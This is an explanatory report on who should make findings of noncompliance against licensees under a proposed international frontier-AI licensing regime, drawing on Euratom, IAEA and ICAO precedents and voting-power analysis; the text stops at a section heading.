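# Who decides that a frontier AI licensee is in noncompliance

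## What a finding of noncompliance decides

An international AI licence would permit a developer to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities could endanger public safety. States would create a body by treaty to issue these licences. In return for a licence, the developer, or licensee, would accept terms, which might include declaring every large training run, letting inspectors into its data centres, guarding its models against theft and reporting serious incidents. National regulators license airlines and nuclear power stations in much the same way.

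The licensing body will need a rule for settling accusations that a licensee has broken the terms of its licence. A finding of noncompliance is the formal decision that the licensee did break them. It can lead to revocation, the withdrawal of the licence. An interim suspension may come first, temporarily halting the licensed work while inspectors investigate.

A treaty could leave the finding of noncompliance to the secretariat, the permanent staff whom the body hires for their expertise and who represent no state. It could leave the finding to a board, a smaller group of member states that makes decisions between full conferences. It could also set a technical trigger, a measured event that brings a fixed consequence without any further decision, or require a vote by a supermajority, such as two thirds. Nobody has tried any of these on AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from older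 regimes for nuclear material, chemical weapons, aviation, the deep seabed and trade.

### What exists in December 2026

No international body has the power to issue AI licences. Governments came closest to asking for such a body in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), released on 21 September and signed by 22 leaders. The signatories want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The text does not cover licences or who would judge a breach. It is not binding, as the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories.

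Comparisons with nuclear regulation were common that month. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, one of the two organisers of the Call, likened the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). A few days earlier Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, had urged states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, in an interview published by Lrytas as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and is also a candidate for the UN post, was less keen. He told a debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed makes that difficult", as Legit.ng reported in *UN secretary-general race*. A regime with a handful of licensees rests on the assumption that he is wrong, at least about frontier models, and that only a few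 developers can afford to build them.

So far, the UN has an expert panel on AI and a schedule of meetings. Early in 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 scientists and other experts, who will write a yearly assessment of AI research. The United States voted against the panel and called it an overreach, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) gives 3 and 4 May 2027 as the dates of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a discussion forum for governments and others. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, but Biometric Update notes that such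 a convention would still have to settle whether an international body enforces anything or leaves enforcement to governments.

Countries have little agreement even on holding talks about AI governance. In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the subject by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Donald Trump had already told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The United States and China did reach a deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation calls narrow (*From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). But most frontier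 developers are in those two countries, and the United States opposes the kind of body that would license them.

### Four decisions

Enforcing a licence takes at least four decisions, and different people can make each one.

Somebody first has to establish the facts: whether the licensee trained a model, on which machines, how large the run was, and whether it told anyone. Somebody then has to judge whether those facts breach the licence, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that their thresholds for regulating training runs ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic used to train a model. The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. A run of 10^23 FLOP would be regulated under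 the strictest proposal but not under the loosest.

The third step, after the judgement, is to choose a remedy, which might be a warning, extra inspections, suspension or revocation. The fourth is to carry it out by closing a data centre, stopping a shipment of chips or shutting a product out of a market. This last step needs police, customs officers and courts, which states have. The question of who should decide on noncompliance concerns the first three steps, but the fourth matters because a finding that no state will act on achieves very little.

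The remedy a developer carries out can be much wider than the one the government chose. According to Biometric Update, in June 2026 the US government had concerns about a reported way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The episode also left people asking what evidence supported the directive and how anyone could review it, which a separate finding of fact might have made easier.

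Designers of a regime can split the first three decisions or bundle them. The nuclear regime splits them, with inspectors reporting and a board of states judging. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would bundle them by giving a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, both oversight of audits and the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable. That arrangement relies heavily on the science of testing models, yet the same review cites a 2024 statement by Britain's institute that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Whether a licensee failed to declare a training run is mostly a matter of fact, so it is much easier to decide than whether a model is dangerous, which is mostly a matter of judgement.

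### The licensee and its sponsoring state

Each licensee has a sponsoring state, which answers for it and may also own, fund or protect it. The two are separate parties, even when both are called "the Americans" or "the Chinese", and they can differ in guilt. A company may hide a training run from its own government, or a government may order a run that the company would rather have declared. They also differ in what they can do about the outcome, since the company can stop training but only the state can force it to.

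A company has no seat on a board of states, but the state that sponsors it may well have one. If the charge names only the company, the sponsoring state is not formally a party to the case and keeps its vote, unless the rules expressly take that vote away.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms. It would check whether a state's oversight meets an agreed minimum standard, and that state's own regulators would deal with the developers. Other states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could refuse to sell specialised chips there. The paper models this arrangement on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. It argues that the arrangement would ease the worries of states with frontier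 laboratories about trade secrets leaking to foreign inspectors, and that a domestic regulator can respond to a violation quickly.

If licences are issued to firms, the company responsible for an undeclared run is the accused. If certificates are issued to jurisdictions, the run alone need not put anyone in breach of an international obligation. If the national regulator discovers the run within a week and punishes the developer, the state has arguably done all that its certificate requires. If the regulator ignores the run, the state is the accused, and the penalty falls on every exporter of AI products in its territory, including developers that declared everything.

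Making the state the licensee addresses a charge of noncompliance to the party with the power to fix the problem, but it also raises the stakes of every finding. A government can distance itself from a company that has broken the rules more easily than from its own violation. Licensing firms instead lets the sponsoring state accept a finding without admitting fault, which is a considerable advantage, though it also allows the state to judge its own developer.

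### Speed, impartiality and buy-in

Speed here means the time between the first credible accusation and an order the licensee must obey. An interim suspension counts as such an order, so a slow procedure may be good enough if the suspension comes quickly. Delay matters more here than in most licensing because a late finding may have nothing left to stop. The model will already be trained, and once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) have left the developer's control, nobody can recover them.

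A procedure is impartial if it produces similar findings in similar cases. If the same evidence against a different licensee, with a different sponsor, would have led to a different finding, the procedure is partial. A procedure can be partial even when every official is honest, for instance if inspectors get better access in some countries than in others.

Buy-in is the willingness of states, above all the sponsoring state and its allies, to act on a finding. A government may think a finding is mistaken and still close the data centre because it wants the regime to survive, or because the consequences of defiance would be too severe. To make defiance harder, Trager and colleagues suggest that states could be required to write enforcement into their own laws as a condition of certification, so that governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Emmanuel Macron made a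 similar proposal at a summit in Barbados in November. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government have signed (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026).

These aims pull against one another in practice. A full hearing for the sponsoring state probably helps buy-in, and it takes time.

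### The two errors

Whoever decides may find a licensee noncompliant when it kept its terms, or clear one that broke them. Changing the decision rule alone usually makes one of these errors less common and the other more common.

Suppose licensees must declare every run above a certain size, and inspectors have to estimate the size of a suspicious run from electricity records. The median estimate is correct, and about two in three estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. One developer has made a run at 0.8 times the limit, which it had no duty to declare. Another has made an undeclared run at 1.5 times the limit. The body declares a breach whenever the estimate exceeds c times the limit. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the chance of a false finding against the first developer is 1 − Φ(ln(c/0.8)/ln 1.5), and the chance of missing the second developer's breach is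 Φ(ln(c/1.5)/ln 1.5), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Raising c lowers the chance of a false finding but raises the chance of missing a breach.

| Cut-off for a breach | False finding against the first developer | Missed breach by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above the limit | 29% | 16% |
| Estimate above twice the limit | 1% | 76% |
| Estimate above the limit, with two in three estimates within a factor of 1.2 | 11% | 1% |

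The higher cut-off in the second row nearly eliminates false findings, but three quarters of breaches like the second developer's go unpunished. Only the last row reduces both kinds of error, and it does so through better measurement, with the cut-off back at its original level. Requiring more votes is much like requiring a higher estimate, so a higher voting threshold is likely to reduce false findings but also let more breaches go unpunished.

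Disputes about the burden of proof are disputes about where to set the cut-off for a finding of noncompliance. Scholefield and colleagues describe one such dispute. Righetti, who writes on tests for dangerous capabilities, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they step in, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. Requiring proof of danger means accepting more missed breaches, and requiring evidence of safety means accepting more false findings. Righetti adds that a model that cannot do the dangerous task in a test is probably safe, but one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. A body that treated every such success as a breach would find a fair number of harmless models in breach.

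Whether it is worse to miss a breach or to find one falsely depends on what the breach could lead to. The harm from missing a dangerous run might be irreversible. A false finding loses the developer money and time, but it can also lead a state whose cooperation the regime needs to stop cooperating, which makes later breaches harder to detect.

### One accused licensee

In a hypothetical regime with ten licensees and a board of fifteen states, inspectors notice that one licensee's data centre drew unusual amounts of power for seven weeks, and they suspect an undeclared training run. The licensee replies that it was serving customers, which also uses a lot of electricity. Its sponsoring state sits on the board and has three reliable allies there, so any finding has probably lost four votes before the board looks at the evidence. If this was a training run, the inspectors' best estimate is that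 it was 1.4 times the size that a licensee must declare. A run of that size would be a breach if the cut-off were set at the declaration threshold, but not if it were set at twice that threshold.

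## The case for an independent secretariat

In the hypothetical case, the sponsoring state and its allies hold four of the fifteen votes on the board, but they would hold none in an independent secretariat. The engineers who read the electricity records would decide whether the licensee had broken the terms of its license, and they would publish their decision without seeking any government's approval.

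The case for letting an independent secretariat decide noncompliance is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a developer carried out an undeclared training run. Such a run leaves traces in server logs, power records and chip inventories. Unlike diplomats, the secretariat's engineers can interpret these records without expert help and reach a decision without asking a foreign ministry how to vote.

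Staff who handle every case are also likely to treat similar cases alike. An official who found one licensee in breach on an estimate of 1.4 times the limit will have to explain why if she clears the next licensee on the same estimate, whereas a state on a board can vote differently in the two cases without giving a reason. Once the staff have published a finding and its evidence, a government that dislikes the finding can reject it but will struggle to suppress it.

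Deciding where to set the cut-off for a breach takes more than engineering expertise, but states could make that decision when they write the rules and leave the secretariat's staff to apply it.

### What independence requires

Staff who represent no state can still depend on several. States can interfere most easily through appointments, since a state that can veto inspectors, or that holds a fixed share of the senior posts, can keep out anyone likely to embarrass it. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the current text of the 1957 Euratom Treaty, limits such interference in the appointment of nuclear inspectors. The European Commission, the EU's permanent executive, recruits the inspectors and has to consult a state only once about each one, before that inspector's first assignment there.

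An official whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to please the governments that renew it. A single long term would reduce this problem but not remove it, because officials want other jobs afterwards. Grossi, for example, is running for UN secretary-general while he heads the IAEA, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto his candidacy.

Financial independence is harder to secure. A state that pays a large share of the budget can threaten to stop paying. Licence fees would free the secretariat from that threat, but with ten licensees, each would supply roughly a tenth of its income, so revoking a licence would cut its own budget. A treaty could soften this with a reserve fund. It would also need to address salaries, because most people who understand frontier training work for the developers, and inspectors hired from them may hope to go back.

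Independent staff also need evidence that the accused did not select. Iraq had accepted full IAEA inspections but pursued a nuclear weapons programme mainly with undeclared material at undeclared sites, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *The changing landscape of non proliferation and the EU* (2019). In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model agreement that lets inspectors take environmental samples and visit some places at two hours' notice, although it has to negotiate the agreement with each state. An AI secretariat confined to the data centres that licensees declare would likewise miss work done at undeclared ones.

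Finally, the staff need the power to publish. A government that must approve a report can delay it indefinitely, and a licensee can claim that any important page contains trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) posts concerns about a state's flight safety on its public website, but it shares the results of its security audits with member states through a secure site, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. Details of a developer's poor security for its model weights would help thieves, so a secretariat might publish its finding that the security is poor and withhold the details.

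### Euratom's power over companies

Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty lets the Commission punish a company that breaks the rules on nuclear material, with no vote by member states. The mildest sanction is a warning, but the Commission can also withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If a company turns them away, the president of the EU's Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel the inspection. If delay is dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, compares these powers only to the Commission's powers in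 competition law.

Governments have given up deciding individual cases but have kept some control. Their ministers, meeting in the Council, must approve the regulation on which records companies keep. Governments also nominate the commissioners, so the Commission is more political than a staff of experts would be.

The Commission has used its power to appoint administrators once, against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), a company with about 200 employees at Lingen in West Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers moved a pallet of uranium containers on 8 May 1990 to take out one box, then left the pallet outside, next to the empty containers, with three full boxes still on it. Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry with a shipment of empties for ANF's parent company in Richland, Washington. The employee in charge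 noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed that the containers were empty, and replaced the labels with ones for empty containers. Boxes holding about 147 kilograms of material containing enriched uranium then flew from Luxembourg to Seattle. ANF found out when a routine radiation check at Richland detected the boxes.

| Event | Date | Days after ANF told the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| ANF reports the shipment | 16 May 1990 | 0 |
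| Hearing in Brussels | 13 July 1990 | 58 |
| Commission finds infringements and orders administration | 1 August 1990 | 77 |
| Administrators start work | 21 August 1990 | 97 |
| ANF appeals | 6 October 1990 | 143 |
| Court orders immediate enforcement | 7 December 1990 | 205 |
| Administrators' term ends | 21 December 1990 | 219 |
| Court gives judgment | 21 January 1993 | 981 |

The Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert nuclear material. ANF's annual stock-take had matched its books to within about 0.1%. But the company had exported a significant quantity of enriched uranium without noticing, and the Commission thought this too serious for a warning. It gave the administrators access to every document and the power to instruct managers and staff on the control of nuclear material. West Germany had to agree to the choice of administrators. ANF replied that the state of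 Lower Saxony had already ordered it to tighten its procedures, and that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors, according to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990).

Seventy-seven days from report to finding is fairly quick, but the case was easy because ANF had reported itself and contested none of the facts. A dispute that inspectors raised at Dounreay, a British nuclear site, took about a year. They pointed out weaknesses in the site's accounts after a stock-take in March 1991, and the European Commission held a hearing the following February and issued its warning in March 1992. The licensee in the hypothetical case denies that any training run took place, so its case would probably look more like Dounreay's than ANF's.

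In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, counts eight sanctions under Article 83. All except Lingen were warnings, and the last came in 2006. Four went to British operators and one to a French operator, so the Commission was willing to find against companies in states with nuclear weapons, though it might not have done more than warn them. It has never used its most severe sanction, withdrawing nuclear material.

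When the European Commission (2006) warned the operator of Sellafield in England, it found the site's accounting and reporting inadequate but did not find that any material had gone missing. An AI licence could similarly require developers to keep records of what each large cluster of chips was doing. If the accused licensee could not show what its data centre did during those seven weeks, the secretariat could find a breach of the record-keeping duty without proving that a secret run took place. This breach would justify a lighter penalty than a secret run, but the staff could establish it much sooner.

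Kilb, who worked for Euratom, credits its powers for the fact that nobody has detected a major diversion since 1958. That claim depends on how hard its inspectors looked. They made 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, but Mildenstein notes that they do not routinely use methods meant to uncover undeclared activity, such as environmental sampling. The Euratom treaty also exempts material for defence. In an AI treaty, that exemption could be very large, because the same model can write software for a bank and for an army, and a sponsoring state could remove a training run from the secretariat's oversight by calling it military.

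### What an appeal costs

An appeal to the Court of Justice suspends an Article 83 sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. ANF appealed on 6 October 1990, almost seven weeks after its administrators had started work. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement in November, and the Court granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave. The suspension did little harm because ANF had told the Court that it did not oppose their staying to the end. A company that wanted them out could have relied on the suspension for the 62 days between the appeal and the Court's order.

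An AI licensee could finish a training run within 62 days. The unusual power use in the hypothetical case lasted 49 days. A developer ordered to stop on the first day of such a run could appeal, keep training while the appeal suspended the order, and finish before a court as quick as this one reinstated the order.

The final ruling took far longer. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) considered whether a sanction requires a continuing infringement and whether the penalty was proportionate. By then the administrators had been gone for 25 months, so the judgment could not affect their work, but it mattered for later cases. Mildenstein cites it for the principle that the Commission can act on past infringements as well as continuing ones. Under that principle, an AI developer could not escape a finding by ending its run on the day the inspectors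 arrive.

A regime could keep the appeal and avoid most of the delay by reversing Euratom's default, so that an interim suspension stays in force until a reviewer lifts it. The reviewer would have a few days to decide, as the Court's president does when a company refuses an inspection. The licensee would then bear the cost of a mistaken suspension, so the treaty ought to offer compensation.

Someone outside the secretariat should hear appeals, because people who have spent months building a case tend to believe it. Euratom partly divides the work. Inspectors report infringements, commissioners decide on them, and judges who work for neither hear the company's objections. A secretariat could do much the same by putting investigators and deciding officials in separate departments and sending appeals to an outside panel. The deciding officials would still be colleagues of the investigators,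 which is one reason to let the panel re-examine the evidence as well as the procedure.

### Thailand's red flag

ICAO audits how well states supervise their own airlines, but it cannot ground an airline. When it finds a serious failure, it can publish a significant safety concern, which means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that it applies ICAO's standards effectively (Creedy, 2017, *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"*).

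ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. The Thai regulator then missed a deadline for fixing the problems, according to The Nation's *ICAO's lifting of red flag a significant turning point for Thailand* (2017). On 18 June, ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its website. The US Federal Aviation Administration later moved Thailand into a lower safety category, which limited Thai airlines' flights to and from American airports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017).

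The Thai government responded by splitting its aviation department into three bodies, one of them a new regulator. It brought in experts from Britain, France, Japan and the EU, and made the airlines apply for new operating certificates. Eleven had received them by the time ICAO lifted the red flag, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017). ICAO's auditors returned in September 2017 to check progress on 33 concerns, most of them about how Thailand certified airlines. An ICAO committee met on 6 October, nine days after the auditors finished, and ICAO lifted the flag after almost 28 months. Arab News' *Thai airlines get safety boost as UN agency lifts 'red flag'* (2017) called this a major boost to Thailand's struggling airlines.

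So a government reorganised a department after a published finding that had no order behind it. ICAO can also answer the charge that it singles states out, because it audits nearly all of them. By January 2025 its safety programme had reached 187 member states, or 97%, according to ICAO. An AI secretariat that inspected all ten licensees on a schedule could likewise compare the accused licensee's results with those of the other nine.

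ICAO still has to judge which shortcomings to flag. On average, states implement only about 68% of what the audits cover, yet at the end of 2024 ICAO had just nine unresolved significant safety concerns, in six states, so most shortcomings are not flagged. An AI secretariat would have the same discretion over late reports and incomplete logs, and a sponsoring state that lost a close case would say that the staff had used that discretion unfairly.

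### When the sponsoring state is a great power

A great power can ignore what a secretariat publishes, and the secretariat's staff may also depend on that power for intelligence. If a tip from one government's spies starts an investigation, that government has influenced which licensees come under suspicion, however honest the staff are. Regular inspections of every licensee reduce this dependence, but they do little to find an undeclared data centre.

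The Thai case is a partial answer to the objection. ICAO did not need to bind the United States, because American officials chose to act on the finding. Thai airlines make money by landing in other countries, so other countries could easily put pressure on them. The rest of the world seems much less likely to close its airports to American airlines.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would put pressure on AI developers through their supply of chips. His proposed International AI Agency would monitor firms and facilities directly. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and whether their security matched those policies. Later, its auditors might visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Under a companion treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if the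 agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. An embargo is harder to evade when there are few suppliers, and Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

These certificates would give the agency considerable power over importing states, so it matters who inside the agency grants them. Belfield's model is the IAEA, and if the agency copied it closely, staff would collect the evidence but a board of states would decide whether there was noncompliance. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the decision to a network of AI safety institutes, but those institutes belong to national governments, so the American institute would be judging American developers. An independent secretariat is supposed to avoid that conflict of interest.

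Belfield also uses chips to explain why states would agree to this, and Euratom's history supports him. The United States was the main supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s and wanted to track its exports. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, European governments set up their own inspections mainly to buy American material without letting American inspectors in. They accepted a powerful inspectorate because they needed the material and could not get it without one.

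An AI developer that sells most of its services abroad, and whose country imports its chips, would have about as much to lose from a published finding as the Thai airlines did. An American developer would have less to fear, since it has a huge home market and American companies design most of the chips. An embargo against it would require Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips and the machines that print them, to defy the US government. China is already subject to American export controls on advanced chips, so the threat of losing access to them has less force there.

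Market pressure is also slow. Thailand needed more than two years to clear its flag, whereas the most capable AI systems take months to train. And a developer that keeps a new model for its own research can't lose foreign customers for it. A published finding could probably push a careless national regulator to reform, as one did in Thailand, but it would be a poor way to stop a training run.

If a great power sponsors the licensee, the secretariat's finding would mainly serve as evidence for others. Foreign governments could use it to justify restrictions, and legislators and courts in the sponsoring state could use it against a government that wanted to ignore the noncompliance. If the sponsoring state refused to stop the run, other states would have to decide how to respond, and they may be more willing to act on a finding they helped make.

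## The case for a board of states

The case for a board of states is that revoking a frontier developer's licence requires state power as well as a judgment on the evidence. Governments might have to send police to a data centre, stop chip shipments and bear any retaliation by the sponsoring state. The states that must carry out the revocation should therefore decide on it and answer for it.

Governments can answer for a decision in a way that staff cannot. If a government votes to revoke a licence, its parliament can question the minister responsible and voters can remove her, whereas the head of a secretariat is unelected. Voting also slightly commits a government to the decision, because it will find it awkward to keep selling chips to a developer whose training run it voted to stop.

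A board can also weigh matters outside an engineer's job. In the hypothetical case, the engineers can estimate the size of the suspicious run, but whether to revoke the licence depends partly on how the sponsoring state would respond. It might leave the regime and take its other licensees with it. The staff would be making foreign policy without authority if they weighed that risk, but ignoring it might mean losing the whole regime over one run.

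The staff may prefer this arrangement too. Inspectors need to get back into a licensee's data centres the month after it is found in noncompliance, and they will probably find that easier if somebody else made the finding. Findlay (2016) argues in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that declaring Iran in noncompliance was a job for the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council, using evidence and analysis from the staff. He also wants the Board to be free to treat a technical slip differently from deliberate, systematic cheating.

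### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The Board of Governors consists of 35 IAEA member states. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how a case reaches the Board and what the Board can do about it.

Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to immediately correct any noncompliance the Board "finds to have occurred", and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state fails to comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for nuclear material and equipment back. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where every member has a vote, suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds majority. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent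 members can veto them.

The Board's own penalties are weak. It can only take back what the IAEA or its members have supplied, because the agency's founders expected it to provide states with nuclear material and equipment. A state that built its nuclear programme without such help has little to lose until its case reaches the Security Council. A licensing body would be in a stronger position because it could always withdraw a licence, though that would hurt only a developer that needed one.

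In practice the procedure is looser than the Statute suggests. According to Findlay, the Director General may try to settle a problem with the state before it reaches the Board. He also has some control over the report's wording. In 2003 the United States pressed the staff to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping that this would send the case to the Security Council automatically. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to avoid a finding at that point. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked the Agency's lawyers, who concluded that he could choose whether and when to report noncompliance and whether to use the word. His report used "breaches" instead. The Board copied his language and used "non-compliance" only in a later resolution.

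This episode weakens the argument that a board shields the staff from politics. Governments that want a particular finding will pressure whoever writes the report, because the report shapes what the board can plausibly decide. They also have influence through the Board, which appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and controls him under the Statute. An AI treaty could reduce the pressure by requiring the staff to answer fixed questions in every report, including whether they think the licensee broke its terms.

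Once a report arrives, the Board usually tries to agree without a vote, a habit diplomats call the Vienna spirit. Fyhr (2024), who works on nuclear affairs at Finland's mission in Vienna, writes in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* that states have increasingly challenged this habit in recent years and that the Board now votes more often. Findlay adds that the evidence is seldom overwhelming and that governors tend to ask for more verification and more reports. Some doubt the evidence, while others want to give the state time to explain itself. They may also want to keep control of the case rather than send it to a Security Council they cannot predict. The Board has sometimes decided not to send the Council a clear case of noncompliance.

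Whether the Statute allows this is disputed. Ford (2009), in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, points out that under the Statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance, and that the same article of the Statute requires inspectors to report it first. He concludes that noncompliance is a technical question for the inspectors and that the Board has no flexibility. In his view, the Agency broke its own law by taking years to report Iran. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, by contrast, lists a formal finding by the Board as a separate step. The Statute's text seems to support Ford on the duty to report a finding but not on who makes it, since it refers to noncompliance that the Board finds to have occurred.

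Most inspections take place under comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a country and give the Board still more discretion. Findlay notes that these agreements do not use the word "non-compliance". They require the Board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Member states have never tried to agree on a definition of noncompliance, so even the number of cases is uncertain. Findlay counted eight in 2016, while the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2022) counted six.

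An AI treaty could avoid much of this argument by defining a breach and specifying when the board's duty to act begins. If the duty begins when the staff report a breach, the board must vote by a deadline and its members must take a public position. If it begins only when the board makes its own finding, a board that dislikes the case can keep asking for more information.

### Who gets a seat

Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute gives each of the Board's 35 members one vote, although people sometimes describe the voting as weighted. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting. The budget needs two thirds, and the Board can decide by a simple majority to require two thirds for other kinds of decision. On the usual reading of "present and voting", abstentions don't count, so 12 states could find another state in noncompliance if 11 voted against and the other 12 abstained.

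The way the Board fills its seats favors the most advanced nuclear states. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects another 22 members for two years, and they cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. The holders of the other 13 seats, which are designated, can return every year. A leading nuclear state therefore has one vote, like every other member, but can stay on the Board indefinitely.

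States bargained hard over this arrangement, as Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. The American draft of 1955 proposed 16 seats: five for the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five for other major producers and contributors, and only six for states elected by the General Conference. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium, then a major producer of the raw materials, replied that there would be no Agency without the producers.

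In 1956 twelve states agreed on a board of 23, with seats spread over eight regions much as India had suggested. At the conference that adopted the Statute later that year, these states and their allies were reluctant to reopen what they called a delicate balance. States have since enlarged the Board twice, in changes that took effect in 1963 and 1973. From 1977 to 1999 they argued over how to distribute the elected seats among regions, and the resulting amendment had still not entered into force in 2026. An amendment needs acceptance by two thirds of all members. Fyhr put the membership at 178 in September 2023, so two thirds would be 119 governments.

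The founders of an AI board should therefore expect their first agreement to last for decades. They would also have trouble copying the IAEA's test of technical advancement. In 1956 Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Proof would be harder to obtain in AI, because developers keep many of their most capable systems private and the ranking can change within months. The board could designate its leading members every year, as the IAEA does, but it would first need to agree on how to measure advancement.

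A more serious difficulty is that the test for designated seats would give a permanent place on the board to the governments with the most cases to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, as VCDNP explains. It doesn't oblige the five nuclear-weapon states that it recognises to do so, so some of the most powerful members of the IAEA's Board seldom have to worry about a case against themselves. In an AI regime, by contrast, the most advanced states would be the ones that sponsor the licensees.

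### Weighted votes

Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes rise with its quota, the amount it subscribes to the Fund, so the United States has far more votes than Tonga. An AI board could weight votes by budget contributions, population or computing capacity. If the states that enforce a finding should decide on it, weighting votes by each state's part in enforcement would be most consistent. The Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines, would then have more votes than many larger countries.

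Voting weights can be a misleading measure of power, because a member's votes matter only if they can change the result. The Banzhaf index measures how often they do. For each member, it counts the winning combinations of members in which that member is decisive, meaning that the combination would lose without it. A member's Banzhaf share is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

Suppose that a board has four members. A has 40 votes, B has 35, C has 15 and D has 10, and a finding needs 51. A can win with either B or C, and any three members can win together. A is decisive in five winning combinations, B and C in three each, and D in one. B has more than twice as many votes as C but no more power, because each can win with A's support and otherwise needs both of the other members. D is decisive only when it joins B and C against A.

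| Votes needed for a finding | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| 70 of 100 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Without A: more than half of the other 60 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Without A: still 51 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Without A: 70% of the other 60 | – | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

If a finding needs 70 votes instead, A and B can each block it, and together they can pass it without anyone else. C and D still have a quarter of the votes between them, but they can no longer affect any result. Smaller states negotiating an AI treaty would need to look at the voting threshold as well as their share of the votes, because a 15% share could give them a quarter of the voting power or none of it.

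### Taking away the sponsoring state's vote

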